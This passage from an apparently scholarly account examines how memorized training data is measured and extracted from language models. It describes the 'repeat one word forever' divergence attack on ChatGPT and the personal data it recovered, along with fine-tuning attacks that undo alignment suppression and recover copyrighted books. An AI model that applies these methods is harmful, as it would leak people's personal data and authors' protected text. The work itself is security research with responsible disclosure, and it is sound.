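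Cooper and colleagues had loosened the original rule for success, requiring the model to give the sentence an average probability of 0.9 per token rather than to produce it under greedy decoding. Llama 2 may still have memorized Gretzky's line, which is all over the internet. The experiment only shows that finding a shorter prompt is not enough to prove memorization.

### Setting a threshold with unseen text

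Cooper and colleagues conclude that any claim of extraction needs a matched comparison. The researcher collects controls, which are passages that the model cannot have seen but that resemble the passages under test in source, format and length. The researcher prompts the model in the same way for both groups and gives each passage a score, usually the probability that the model will output it given the prompt. A passage from the training data counts as memorized only if its score is too high to be explained by the model's ability to predict similar unseen text.

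To decide how high is high enough, the researcher first chooses an acceptable false-positive rate, α. This is the probability of declaring an unseen passage memorized. With N controls, the test gives each candidate passage the value

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

and claims memorization if p is no greater than α. This is the same as ranking the controls from highest to lowest and requiring the candidate to beat the one at position K, where K is α × (N + 1), rounded down.

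Suppose a researcher has 999 controls and accepts a false-positive rate of 1 percent. K = 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the threshold is the 10th highest control score. If six controls score at least as high as a candidate, p = 7/1,000, or 0.7 percent, and the researcher can claim memorization. If the candidate ties with the 10th highest control, at least ten controls score as high as it does, so p is at least 11/1,000, or 1.1 percent, and the researcher makes no claim.

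If the candidate is an unseen passage of the same kind as the controls, it is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 positions when all the scores are ranked together. It therefore lands in the top 10 with probability 10/1,000, which is the 1 percent the researcher chose. This holds regardless of how the model works or how its scores are distributed. Tied scores lead to fewer false claims.

Comparing training passages with controls also handles the repeat-after-me prompt without a special rule. When the model merely copies the prompt, controls score as high as training passages, so the threshold rises with the control scores and no passage exceeds it.

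The number of controls, N, limits how strong a claim can be, because p cannot be smaller than 1/(N + 1). With 999 controls, the test can support a false-positive rate as low as 0.1 percent, but only if the candidate outranks every control. With only 50 controls, it can never support a claim at a 1 percent rate.

The 1 percent rate is an average over all the sets of controls that the researcher might have drawn, so one particular set may give a threshold that is somewhat too low or too high. If the controls are independent random draws, a formula from Cooper and colleagues gives the spread. With 999 controls and the 10th highest score as the threshold, the true rate lies between about 0.5 and 1.7 percent for 95 percent of control sets.

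The false-positive rate also applies to each passage separately, so a researcher who tests 5,000 unseen passages at a rate of 1 percent should expect about 50 false claims. To estimate how much of a large collection a model has memorized, Cooper and colleagues therefore subtract this rate from the share of training passages above the threshold.

### Ten tokens against fifty

Cooper and colleagues applied the comparison to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data end, and used 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024 as controls. They prompted the model with 50 tokens from each passage and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the next 10 or 50 tokens.

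| | Next 10 tokens | Next 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate from unseen passages | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability needed to pass at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Share of training passages memorized at that rate, after subtraction | 1.06% | 2.64% |

Testing only training passages would have given an extraction rate of 7.54 percent for the 10-token test. But the model also reproduced unseen passages, often enough to give a false-positive rate of 1.84 percent, about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. The formula certifies this false-positive rate, which is very slightly higher than the raw share of unseen passages that the model reproduced. The comparison shows that a 10-token match is weak evidence that any one passage was copied, but it can't identify which of the roughly 377 reproduced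 training passages were lucky guesses.

The 50-token test found far fewer reproduced passages, but nearly all of them reflect memorization. The false-positive rate of 0.04 percent came from a single control passage, and Cooper and colleagues found that this passage had been in the training data.

The lower half of the table uses each passage's probability under top-k sampling with k = 40, rather than a yes-or-no result from greedy decoding. Unseen 10-token strings can be so predictable that a training passage of that length needs a probability of 0.95 to stand out from unseen text. A 50-token passage needs only about nine in a million, or an average of 0.79 per token, because models almost never predict unseen text that well for 50 tokens in a row. The 50-token test therefore detects more than twice as much memorization at the same false-positive rate, although the model reproduces far fewer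 of the longer strings.

This gives the 50-token rule some of the support that the comparison of news articles could not, but the two procedures differ. Cooper and colleagues tested whether the model would reproduce one particular continuation, while Nasr and colleagues let a model write freely and looked for its words anywhere in a huge dataset, which makes chance matches much more likely. They did not directly measure the false-positive rate of that search, although the rule's wide margin makes a high rate unlikely.

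### Whether models reproduce text they never saw

Cooper and colleagues respond to the two 2025 papers mainly by disputing what counts as unseen text. Popular text exists online in many slightly different copies, so removing one copy from the training data leaves the others. A model trained on a copy with one comma changed has effectively trained on the passage. They therefore treat a passage as unseen only if the training data contain no near-verbatim version of it. They say neither paper removed such near-duplicates, so some of the completions that the two papers attribute to general ability may have been memorized.

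This is a serious objection, but Cooper and colleagues do not report how many of the completions in those papers would be explained by near-duplicates. When they tested long passages with one model and one source, word-for-word completion of unseen text almost disappeared. They also argue that the failure of one procedure does not discredit the others. Some extraction methods do produce unseen text, and a matched comparison will show it.

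Copying is harder to show for computer code than for Wikipedia text, because programmers solve the same problems in the same ways. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) kept the text the same and compared two versions of a model. Their target was OLMo 3 32B after a late stage of training that included a set of Python functions, and their reference was the same model before that stage. They prompted both with the code just before each function and the function's opening.

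The target model produced a near-verbatim copy 1.6 percent of the time, and the reference model did so 1.2 percent of the time, so most of the apparent leakage did not come from this stage of training. Meeus and colleagues offer two explanations. The Python functions were rewritten versions of existing code, so the reference model may have been trained on near-identical originals earlier. Or much of the code may have been boilerplate that any good model can complete. Cooper and colleagues and their opponents disagree over the same two possibilities, and this result cannot distinguish between them either.

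Testing two versions of a model on the same passages removes the need to find comparable text, but it requires access that outsiders seldom have. The ideal reference would be a second model trained on everything except the passage in question. Training one is impractical at this scale, so Meeus and colleagues used checkpoints that the developers had saved during training. Outsiders studying a commercial model can usually access only one version, so they have to compare its behavior on different texts.

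### Finding text the model has not seen

Some control passages may themselves have been in the training data. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 Wikipedia controls were, because new entries often reuse older text. Such passages score high and raise the threshold, so the test misses memorized text. At the strictest setting, where a passage has to beat every control, removing the 12 passages raised measured memorization from 0.44 percent to 3.06 percent.

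The other error is more dangerous for anyone claiming extraction. If the controls are harder to predict than the training passages for reasons unrelated to memorization, the threshold will be too low, and ordinary guesses will pass as memorization. Controls chosen by date run this risk, since recent text mentions people and events that the model has never encountered. Al Sahili and colleagues describe earlier work on membership-inference tests in which the unseen text was chosen by date. A simple program could tell the training text from the unseen text almost perfectly using only the words in each passage, without the language model. When other researchers took both groups from the Pile's training and test portions, existing membership-inference methods did little better than guessing.

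Cooper and colleagues also chose their Wikipedia controls by date, and they acknowledge that even careful selection can leave some mismatch. A difference in vocabulary matters only if it changes how predictable the passages are, which they did not separately rule out. Such a difference could hardly explain the 50-token result under greedy decoding, where the model reproduced 37 training passages and one control, which turned out not to be a valid control. It is a greater concern for results that depend on a small difference in probability.

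Some texts have no close match to use as a control. There will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a researcher testing whether a model has memorized the existing ones must compare them with other mysteries or general English prose. Cooper and colleagues accept such comparisons if researchers describe the controls and weaken their claims accordingly.

For living authors, the control was a later book by the same writer. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books from its training data and set the threshold for each at the highest probability the model gave to any 50-token stretch of the later book. *Sunrise on the Reaping* (2025), the control for *The Hunger Games* (2008), quotes Edgar Allan Poe's poem "The Raven", which the model has certainly seen, so the researchers removed that and other quotations before setting the threshold.

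By this measure, the model had memorized 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3 percent of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* and virtually nothing of Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*. The thresholds lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. A probability of 10⁻²¹ over 50 tokens is an average of 0.38 per token, which is higher than anywhere in the control. But nobody could extract such a passage by repeated sampling, because at a thousand attempts a second, a 95 percent chance of seeing it once would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

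The book test has no certified false-positive rate, because neighbouring 50-token stretches share most of their words and so are not independent draws from a larger population. To see how much the results depended on borderline cases, the researchers raised each threshold by a factor of 100,000. The figure fell to 46.4 percent for *The Hunger Games* and 28.4 percent for Coates's book, so most of the evidence was well above the original thresholds.

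### What a failed test means

A passage that stays below the threshold may still be memorized. The test limits how often researchers falsely claim memorization, but not how often they miss it. A model may give a memorized passage a low probability after one prompt, yet produce it after a different or longer prompt or with another decoding method. Cooper and colleagues therefore describe their measured rate as a lower bound on what the model has memorized.

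A test that compares only wording can also miss a copy. Meeus and colleagues studied functions that a model reproduces with the same behaviour but different text, for example with new variable names and a different structure. They had an AI coding agent write 10 sets of inputs for each original function, run the original and the model's version on all of them, and compare the results. They counted a function as memorized if the two versions gave matching results on at least 80 percent of the inputs, the wording differed, and the reference model did not produce an equivalent function.

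Between 0.3 and 3.4 percent of the functions met these conditions, depending on the model and the programming language. A search for similar wording missed more than 90 percent of the functions that the agent's tests flagged. The agent could reach a verdict on only about nine functions in ten. The researchers had selected functions with distinctive logic, so the rates do not describe code in general.

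The 618 passages that GPT-Neo 6B had failed to complete are clearer cases of copying, because the model later produced them word for word in response to unrelated prompts. ChatGPT also usually failed to complete passages that it had already output in full in response to a different prompt.

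## The attack that made ChatGPT diverge

ChatGPT was harder to test than the open models because its users could not make it continue a text. A base model given five tokens of Wikipedia continues from the fifth. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT that OpenAI offered to programmers. OpenAI's chat format placed each user message between a general instruction and a marker that opened the assistant's turn. The model began generating after that marker, so it always started a reply, whatever the user had entered.

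The researchers could still ask for a continuation, but the model's training as an assistant interfered. They entered the start of a passage about the BBC, cut off just before the number of staff, and asked the model to write out those words and continue. It replied that the user had not provided complete information about the number of staff. They later showed that the model had memorized this passage. In another attempt, they asked it to copy five random tokens and continue. It copied them, then greeted the user and offered help.

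### A baseline test that found almost nothing

The researchers sent the copy-and-continue request several thousand times with different prompts and collected 50 million tokens. Only 0.02 percent of these belonged to a 50-token string that also appeared in the 9-terabyte auxiliary dataset of web text. Even OPT 1.3B, the smallest of the semi-open models, had reached 0.031 percent. The closest comparison was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but not to hold conversations. At least 0.85 percent of its output consisted of copied strings, about 40 times the rate for gpt-3.5-turbo.

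Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) give two possible explanations for this result in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, the peer-reviewed version of the study. One is that gpt-3.5-turbo had memorized far less than the open models. Since larger models memorize more, it would probably have to be smaller than the open models, which is hard to reconcile with its strong performance. The other is that it had memorized a great deal, but its training as an assistant kept it from reproducing the memorized text. The gap between the two OpenAI models favours the second explanation but does not prove it, because OpenAI had published neither the size nor the training data of either model. Stronger evidence would require extracting memorized text from gpt-3.5-turbo itself.

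### Repeating one word

The researchers made ChatGPT diverge by asking it to repeat the word "poem" forever. It repeated the word several hundred times, then began producing unrelated text that resembled ordinary web pages. When a model diverges, it abandons both the task and its role as an assistant but keeps generating text, much as a base model would. This often happened after fewer than 200 repetitions. A. Feder Cooper, who worked on the study, reports in the thesis *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* that the model diverged in almost every attempt, but only a fraction of the diverged outputs contained training text.

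Much of the rest was nonsense. In one transcript, the model repeated the word "book" and then produced what reads like a long page of fantasy novel reviews. One sentence, a list of series by the children's author Holly Black, matched the auxiliary dataset for dozens of tokens. Elsewhere, the model described a heroine torn between a man named Fowler and a soldier also named Fowler, which was more likely invented than copied. The researchers attributed the transcript's short exact matches, such as a ten-token phrase about something being dark, to chance.

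Only words that form a single token made the model diverge. When the researchers asked it to repeat a word made of two or more tokens, it either kept repeating the word or replied that doing so would not be productive. They measured the difference with 40 words on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, because OpenAI disclosed that model's token probabilities but not those of gpt-3.5-turbo. After about 250 repetitions of a single-token word, the typical probability of one more repetition fell rapidly from 90 percent to below 0.1 percent. For words of two or three tokens, it was still above 99 percent after several thousand repetitions.

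Some single-token words worked much better than others. The word "company" produced training text 164 times as often as "know", partly because some words led to divergence less often and partly because the text after divergence contained fewer copies of training data. The repeated word also influenced the subject of the copied text. Prompts with "book" or "poem" produced paragraphs from novels and complete poems, including Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". Explicit text came up most when the repeated word was explicit.

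### What the attack recovered

The researchers spent $200 on queries and obtained over 10,000 distinct training passages. The 2025 version gives a count of 27,171 for the same sum. Each passage passed the same 50-token test as the open models' output. The prompts contained one common word and no part of the passages, so someone without the training data could have obtained them. The passages were therefore extractable as well as memorized.

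Copied strings made up about 3 percent of the attack's output. The researchers calculated that this was 150 times the rate in the baseline test and three times the rate of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The 150-fold figure depends on a very small baseline, however. When Nasr and colleagues later sampled 1,000 replies to short Wikipedia prompts, 0.08 percent of the model's tokens were copies, four times the rate in the baseline test. Compared with that sample, the attack's rate would be about 36 times higher.

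Several hundred of the strings were longer than 1,000 characters. The longest, a website's terms of service, ran to over 4,000. The model also reproduced the full abstract of an article in *Nature*, bibliographic details of hundreds of research papers, and fragments of JavaScript apparently left in the training data because OpenAI had not cleaned the web pages properly. It produced a good deal of boilerplate, such as alphabetical lists of countries and copyright notices from computer code. The most convincing evidence of copying came from strings that nobody could guess, including an exact bitcoin address and working web addresses containing random characters. In a few cases it merged two memorized texts, such as the GPL and MIT software licences.

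The 494 ChatGPT outputs described earlier came from this attack. A manual search found about twice as many copies among them as the automatic search of the index did. If that ratio held for the whole attack, the automatic search missed about half of the exact and near-verbatim copies that the model produced.

An attacker without such an index would need another way to tell copied outputs from new ones. Nasr and colleagues tried the GPT-2 attack's score, which compares perplexity with zlib compression. They describe the method as highly accurate and report a precision above 30 percent when they checked against Google and 15 percent against the auxiliary dataset. But 30 percent of the 494 outputs were copies according to Google, and 14 percent according to the dataset, so these figures do not show that the score does better than picking outputs at random.

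### Personal data

To find out how often personal data appeared, the researchers examined 15,000 outputs. They used pattern-matching rules to look for phone and fax numbers, email addresses and postal addresses. They used a language model to look for less regular details, such as email addresses spelled out in words, social media handles, names and birthdays. They then looked up each detail in the auxiliary dataset to exclude any that ChatGPT had invented.

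The researchers confirmed personal data in 16.9 percent of the outputs they checked, about 2,500. Of the outputs that appeared to contain personal data, 85.8 percent contained real personal data. In one example, the model stopped repeating "poem" and produced a person's email signature with their contact information.

The 16.9 percent rate applies to the attack's outputs and doesn't measure how often ordinary users would see a stranger's details. It counts names and web addresses as well as phone numbers. The researchers report recovering the personal information of dozens of individuals, so many of the 2,500 outputs presumably contained business details, public links or the same people's data. Short details are weaker evidence of copying than 50-token strings. A ten-digit phone number is unlikely to match the dataset by accident, but a common name could easily match.

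The 2025 version uses a narrower measure and reports that 1,455 of 15,309 diverged outputs (9.5 percent) contained phone numbers or email addresses. The researchers counted these using only automatic pattern matching, which they caution is not perfectly reliable.

An attacker could choose the word to repeat but could not control whose details appeared. Nasr and colleagues warn that stronger prompts, not yet discovered, might let attackers target specific passages.

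### Estimating how much was left

The number of passages recovered was limited by the researchers' budget, so they tried to estimate how many more they would have found with further queries. They used the Good–Turing method, as they had for the open models. In its basic form, it estimates the probability that the next item drawn will be new from the number of items seen exactly once:

P(next item is new) ≈ N₁ / N

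N is the number of draws so far, and N₁ is the number of items that have appeared once.

Suppose a model has produced copied strings 20 times, with eleven strings appearing once, three appearing twice and one appearing three times. The estimated probability that the next copied string will be new is 11/20, or 55 percent. This is the fraction of the 20 outputs that would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 19, since only the eleven strings that appeared once have no match among the rest.

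To look further ahead, a computer simulates the next draw and updates the counts. If the string is new, twelve strings have now appeared once in 21 draws, and the probability of another new one rises to 57 percent. If the draw repeats a string that had appeared once, ten such strings remain and the probability falls to 48 percent. Repeating this process projects the number of distinct strings for any number of draws. The researchers also smoothed the frequencies, because counts of rare events vary a lot by chance.

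For ChatGPT, a simulation of 10 million generations gave an estimate of at least 1.5 million distinct 50-token strings. Nasr and colleagues recommend against relying on this number. The method estimates the number of unseen strings from how often the seen ones recur, and few of ChatGPT's did. Over 93 percent of the copied strings appeared once, and 4 percent appeared twice. If the remaining 3 percent had appeared three times each, every 100 distinct strings would have come from 110 draws, and the estimated probability that the next copied string was new would still be 93/110, or about 85 percent. Such a sample shows that many strings remain but gives little indication of how many.

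Results from GPT-Neo 6B also gave reason to doubt the ChatGPT estimate. The GPT-Neo estimate became stable only after the researchers had extracted about 500 million strings, and they had well under a thousandth as many from ChatGPT. With less data, the method had predicted less than an eighth of what GPT-Neo could produce, and three other estimators gave even lower figures.

Nasr and colleagues therefore based their preferred estimate on a comparison between ChatGPT and GPT-Neo 6B. ChatGPT produced new copied strings faster than any of the open models, and the rate had barely begun to fall. If it eventually fell as it had for GPT-Neo 6B, ChatGPT would have memorized hundreds of millions of 50-token strings, or about a gigabyte of text. (The strings overlap, so each one adds only about one token of new text.) This estimate is less certain than the count of 10,000 passages the researchers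 recovered, because it assumes that two models of different size and training would run out of new strings in a similar way. The researchers could not test that assumption on ChatGPT with a $200 budget.

### Why a repeated word disrupted the model

Nasr and colleagues suspected that repeating one token many times has an effect similar to that of an end-of-document marker. Developers join many documents into long sequences of training data and put this marker, a special token, between them. Because the documents are unrelated, one doesn't help predict the next, so a model learns to ignore whatever came before the marker. Inserting the marker might make a chat model begin a new document, but OpenAI prevented users from entering it.

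The researchers tested the idea on LLaMA 7B because they could inspect its weights. At each position in a text, a model computes a list of numbers called a query, which helps determine how much weight to give each earlier token. When LLaMA 7B received one token many times in a row, the queries in its last layer rapidly became similar to the query for the marker that opens every LLaMA text. Ordinary text did not have this effect. This is evidence that repetition can bring a model close to its state at the start of a document. It is weaker evidence about the copying of training text, because LLaMA 7B diverged without producing any.

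Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced the resemblance to particular parts of the network. They worked mainly with Llama 2 and found similar patterns in Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral. These models give disproportionate weight to the first token of a text, a pattern known as an attention sink, which earlier research had linked to fluent output. The network's first attention layer marks the first token as different from the others. A few neurons in a later layer then respond to the mark by adding very large values to that token's internal representation, which draws weight toward the token in the layers that follow.

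The first layer produces almost the same output for an opening token as for one in a long run of identical tokens. For each token, it computes a weighted average over that token and everything before it, so the opening token's average contains only itself. Suppose a prompt has 20 other tokens followed by repetitions of "poem", and every token gets equal weight. After 50 repetitions, "poem" makes up 50/70 of the average, or 71 percent. After 500 it makes up 96 percent, and after 5,000 it makes up 99.6 percent. The average is then almost identical to what it would be if "poem" were the opening token.

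In a real model the weights are unequal, but Yona and colleagues prove that as the number of repetitions grows, the model's representation of the last repeated token converges to its representation of that token alone. Positional information does not prevent this, because in these models it affects only the weights, not the content being averaged.

Experiments on Llama 2 showed the effect at realistic lengths. Yona and colleagues repeated words such as "cat" and "the" 500 times after a short introduction, and found that the first layer's output was close to its output for the same word alone. The repeated tokens also had the large internal values that the opening token normally has. When the researchers switched off the neurons responsible, these values shrank for both the opening token and the repeated ones. This is causal evidence that the same neurons act in both cases, which the similarity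 measured in LLaMA 7B could not provide.

The account fits two observations about ChatGPT. If a word consists of two tokens, the average mixes both and resembles neither, which would explain why such words failed. The proof also implies that the model ends up in the state it would be in after reading the repeated word once at the start of a text, which may be why "book" and "poem" led to literature. Both explanations are inferences, because Yona and colleagues could not inspect the weights of gpt-3.5-turbo.

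### Why the text that followed was copied

Nasr and colleagues ran the repetition test on 12 open models. All of them diverged from the task, at very different rates, but most did so without producing training text. The table compares some of these models with ChatGPT and with results from two later tests. The researchers measured copying in different ways, so only large differences between the rows are meaningful.

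| Model | Divergence | Copied text |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | In almost every attempt | About 3% of tokens |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44% of 3,750 outputs | 0.35% of tokens in diverged outputs |
| Llama 2 70B | 78% of 500 outputs | 0.2% of outputs |
| LLaMA 65B | Frequent | Under 0.14% of cases |
| Pythia 1.4B and 6.9B | Frequent | Under 0.05% of cases |

The figures for Llama 2 70B come from Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, who looked for a signal that separates divergence into copied text from divergence into nonsense. For each token, they measured the model's uncertainty about what would come next, using entropy:

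H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 bits if the model gives one token a probability of 1, and 10 bits if it gives 1,024 tokens a probability of 1/1,024 each. Before Llama 2 switched from repeating a word to copying Psalm 23, its entropy jumped and stayed high for many consecutive tokens. In outputs that turned into nonsense or kept repeating the word, any rise was smaller or shorter.

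Ko and colleagues conclude that sustained uncertainty is necessary for copied text to appear but does not guarantee it. The repetition test is weak evidence that it is necessary, because 0.2 percent of 500 outputs is a single copied passage. Better evidence comes from prompts they designed to keep entropy high, which produced word-for-word training text from Llama 2 70B in 22.2 percent of attempts, compared with 10.8 percent for random tokens and 8.6 percent for short Wikipedia excerpts. Entropy should also be high if repetition returns the model to the start of a document, since a new document could begin in almost any way.

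Carlini and colleagues extracted memorized pages from GPT-2 from this kind of starting point, entering only the start-of-text marker. Without a prompt, a model's first words depend mostly on how its training documents began. If those words match the opening of a heavily memorized page, the most probable continuation is the rest of that page.

That does not explain why ChatGPT copied so much more than other diverging models. Nasr and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained it on the same data many times. With so many users to serve, OpenAI would have had the same reason as Meta with LLaMA to train a smaller model for longer. Good web text is limited, so longer training means repeating the same pages. The researchers ran their extraction test on models that others had trained for different numbers of passes over parts of a public web dataset, and recovered more from those with more passes.

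OpenAI has not disclosed how many passes it made over the training data, so this remains a guess. Repeated passes alone do not always produce a high rate of copying. GPT-2 went through its data about 12 times, and only 0.135 percent of its output was copied, although it is a much smaller model.

Differences in how much the models memorized probably cannot explain the whole gap either. With short Wikipedia prompts, LLaMA 65B copied nearly as much as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so ordinary prompts could extract plenty of text it had memorized. Yet when LLaMA 65B diverged, it almost never produced memorized text. Nasr and colleagues leave the reason to future research.

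### Disclosure, and tests on other production models

Milad Nasr noticed the strange behaviour on July 11, 2023, but the team did not realize that the model was producing training data until July 31, when they compared its outputs with the Pile. In early August, several other people independently discovered that repetition disrupted ChatGPT, but they too did not notice that some of the resulting text was copied.

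The researchers, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, whose parent company competes with OpenAI, reported the problem to OpenAI on August 30. They gave the company 90 days to respond, a standard period in software security, and published on November 28. They also sent their findings to the developers of the other models they had studied. OpenAI has since patched this particular prompt.

The 2023 paper states that, to its authors' knowledge, the attack worked on no other production model they had tested. The 2025 version limits this claim to the time of discovery because Google released its Gemini models afterwards. The researchers spent $113 querying Gemini 1.5 Pro and recovered text from 23 training documents, or nearly $5 per document. The attack did not work on GPT-4.

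## Why safety training hid memorized text without removing it

The divergence attack gave Nasr and colleagues a collection of passages that they knew ChatGPT had memorized, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial model. They used these passages to check the ordinary test for memorization, called the discoverable test. They prompted gpt-3.5-turbo with all but the last 50 tokens of each of the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had produced, then compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the original.

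The model completed 3.5 percent of the passages word for word and another 4 percent with at most five tokens different. It failed on the remaining 92.5 percent, although it had already output all of them in response to a different prompt.

The researchers then gave the same beginnings to the non-conversational gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. It completed 75 percent of the passages exactly and came within five words on 84 percent. The researchers had chosen the passages from the chat model's own output, so any selection bias favoured the chat model, which still did about 20 times worse.

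The instruct model's score shows that the beginnings were long and distinctive enough to bring out the passages. The chat model's earlier output shows that its weights encoded them. The chat model therefore most likely scored low because something about its training as an assistant, or the chat format around each prompt, kept it from continuing text it had memorized. Someone who had OpenAI's training data and ran only this test on the chat model would have found about one in 28 of these passages.

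That ratio does not carry over to other text, because these passages were unusually long and had all been extracted in an attack. But the experiment does show that a low score on an aligned model is weak evidence that the model has memorized little. In a post about the study, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers warned that testing only the aligned model can mask vulnerabilities. They suspected that OpenAI had analysed gpt-3.5-turbo's privacy before launch, because the published accounts of GPT-4 and the coding assistant Copilot include such analyses. But no publication describes how OpenAI built or tested gpt-3.5-turbo.

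The comparison does not show which part of the assistant training hid the text. Nasr and colleagues describe gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as still aligned, though much closer to a base model, in the 2023 paper and as "not aligned" in the 2025 version. Either way, it had learned to follow instructions and still completed most of the passages, so instruction-following alone does not explain why the chat model failed to complete them. The remaining possible causes are the training for conversation, any training to refuse, and the chat format, which nobody outside OpenAI could test separately.

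### Why the text survived later training

OpenAI probably trained the two models on different data after pretraining, yet both had memorized the same passages. Nasr and colleagues infer that the models memorized these passages during pretraining and that later training did not remove them. They cite research in which models forgot memorized text only after several further passes over other data. Assistant training is often orders of magnitude shorter than pretraining, so the researchers expect it to cause little forgetting.

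Assistant training can also suppress memorized text without erasing it. Suppose a base model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, given the tokens before it. The model will produce the whole passage with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. If later training teaches the model to open its replies with a greeting or an apology, the probability of the passage's first token might fall to 0.001 while the other 49 stay the same. The probability of the whole passage then falls to 0.06 percent. Greedy decoding will never produce it, and sampling will take about 1,600 attempts on average.

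In this invented example, training has *suppressed* the passage. The model is now very unlikely to begin it, but once it has produced or been given the first token, it completes the rest with a probability of 61 percent. To *delete* the passage, training would also have to lower the probabilities of the later tokens to the levels the model gives to similar text it has never seen. Training the model to refuse or to open politely does little to lower them, because the model can learn to do either without changing how it would continue the passage.

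Real assistant training changes the probability of more than one token. Outsiders could not observe the change directly in gpt-3.5-turbo, but they could try to reverse it. If the training had only suppressed the memorized text, a small amount of further training in the opposite direction should bring it back.

### Training ChatGPT to continue text again

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small additional dataset. OpenAI sells this as a service. A customer supplies examples, and OpenAI trains a private copy of the model on them without releasing the weights. In the 2025 version of their paper, Nasr and colleagues used fine-tuning for a second attack on ChatGPT. They trained the chat model to complete text as a base model does, instead of replying as an assistant.

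The researchers then prompted the fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo with random five-token blocks from Wikipedia, as in the baseline test that had found almost nothing. It produced copied text over 900 times as often as it had before fine-tuning. The very small baseline inflates this figure, as it did for the divergence attack. With the higher baseline from the researchers' later sample, the figure would be about 225. The share of copied text in the fine-tuned model's output was several times higher than in the diverging model's. The strongest version of the attack recovered training text in more than 23 percent of attempts.

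Fine-tuning also let the researchers choose which text to recover, which divergence had not. The fine-tuned model could reconstruct particular documents, including news articles and books, when given the beginning. The researchers ran both attacks in late 2023 and early 2024 on the versions of ChatGPT then in service, and tried fine-tuning only on ChatGPT, not on Google's Gemini. They expected the fine-tuning attack to be harder to patch than divergence, because a fix would require significant changes to the fine-tuning service.

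The 3.5 percent experiment and the fine-tuning attack support the same explanation. In the experiment, the chat model failed to complete text that it had demonstrably memorized, and in the attack, a short period of fine-tuning restored the copying. However, a fine-tuned model might repeat passages from the fine-tuning data. To rule that out, researchers have to know that the recovered text was absent from that data.

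### Recovering books by training on other authors

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, designed their experiments around that requirement. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, a task that a commercial writing assistant might perform. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors, all left out of the fine-tuning data, and measured how much of the original wording the models reproduced. Earlier attacks on books had usually included some of the real text in the prompt.

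Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o copied almost nothing. It followed the summaries and wrote plausible scenes in its own words, and no copied run was longer than 26 words. Because of the cost, the researchers ran this baseline on all 81 books only for GPT-4o, but they report that Gemini and DeepSeek behaved the same way in a preliminary experiment.

The main measure is coverage, the share of a book's words that the model reproduced. The researchers generated 100 continuations for each passage. A word counts as covered if it falls within a run of at least five words that matches the book in any of these continuations, after the researchers have removed phrases that were already in the summary. If one continuation reproduces words 1 to 6 of a 20-word sentence and another reproduces words 10 to 20, coverage is 17 of 20 words, or 85 percent, even though neither continuation contains the whole sentence.

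Fine-tuning on an author's other books raised coverage of the held-out book to as much as 60 percent. Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels produced higher coverage of books by 32 other authors, partly because the two tests used different books. The researchers put the maximum at 85 to 90 percent, and their highest individual results include 85.1 percent of Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens* for Gemini and 91.9 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* for GPT-4o. The longest continuous copied passage exceeded 460 words.

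The table compares GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on Murakami for six of the books. A run is a stretch of consecutive words the model copied in a single continuation.

| Book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest run before (words) | Longest run after (words) | Separate runs over 20 words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 11 | 394 | 249 |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.3% | 72.3% | 18 | 425 | 551 |
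| *Between the World and Me* | 4.8% | 53.8% | 13 | 354 | 106 |
| *The Client* | 7.7% | 47.2% | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | 5.2% | 43.0% | 12 | 17 | 0 |
| *Human Acts* | 6.3% | 25.4% | 13 | 15 | 0 |

The last three books show why coverage is hard to interpret. GPT-4o apparently reproduced nearly half of John Grisham's *The Client*, but in pieces of 20 words or fewer. Cooper and colleagues criticized this kind of measure for counting short matches as memorization. Five-word runs such as "he looked at his watch" are common in fiction, and a model that gets 100 attempts at every passage has many chances to produce them.

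Liu and colleagues estimated how much coverage arises by chance. Coverage between two unrelated books averaged 0.9 percent. When they compared a fine-tuned model's output for one book with the text of a different book, coverage averaged 11.1 percent. Coverage averaged 48.5 percent after fine-tuning on Murakami, so chance accounts for less than a quarter of it.

The true chance level is probably higher than the researchers' two estimates, which both use unrelated texts. A summary of *The Client* gives its characters and the order of its events, so a skilled writer working from it would match more of Grisham's phrases than one working from a summary of another book. A matched comparison would apply the whole procedure to a novel published after the models' training ended.

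Summaries that gave away more of the original showed little tendency to produce longer copies. Across 73,170 combinations of passage and model, four measures of the overlap between summary and original had correlations within 0.09 of zero with the length of the longest copied run. This makes it unlikely that the long runs came from unusually revealing summaries. The correlations do not show what the chance level would be for a new book, because they cannot detect help that every summary provides to a similar extent.

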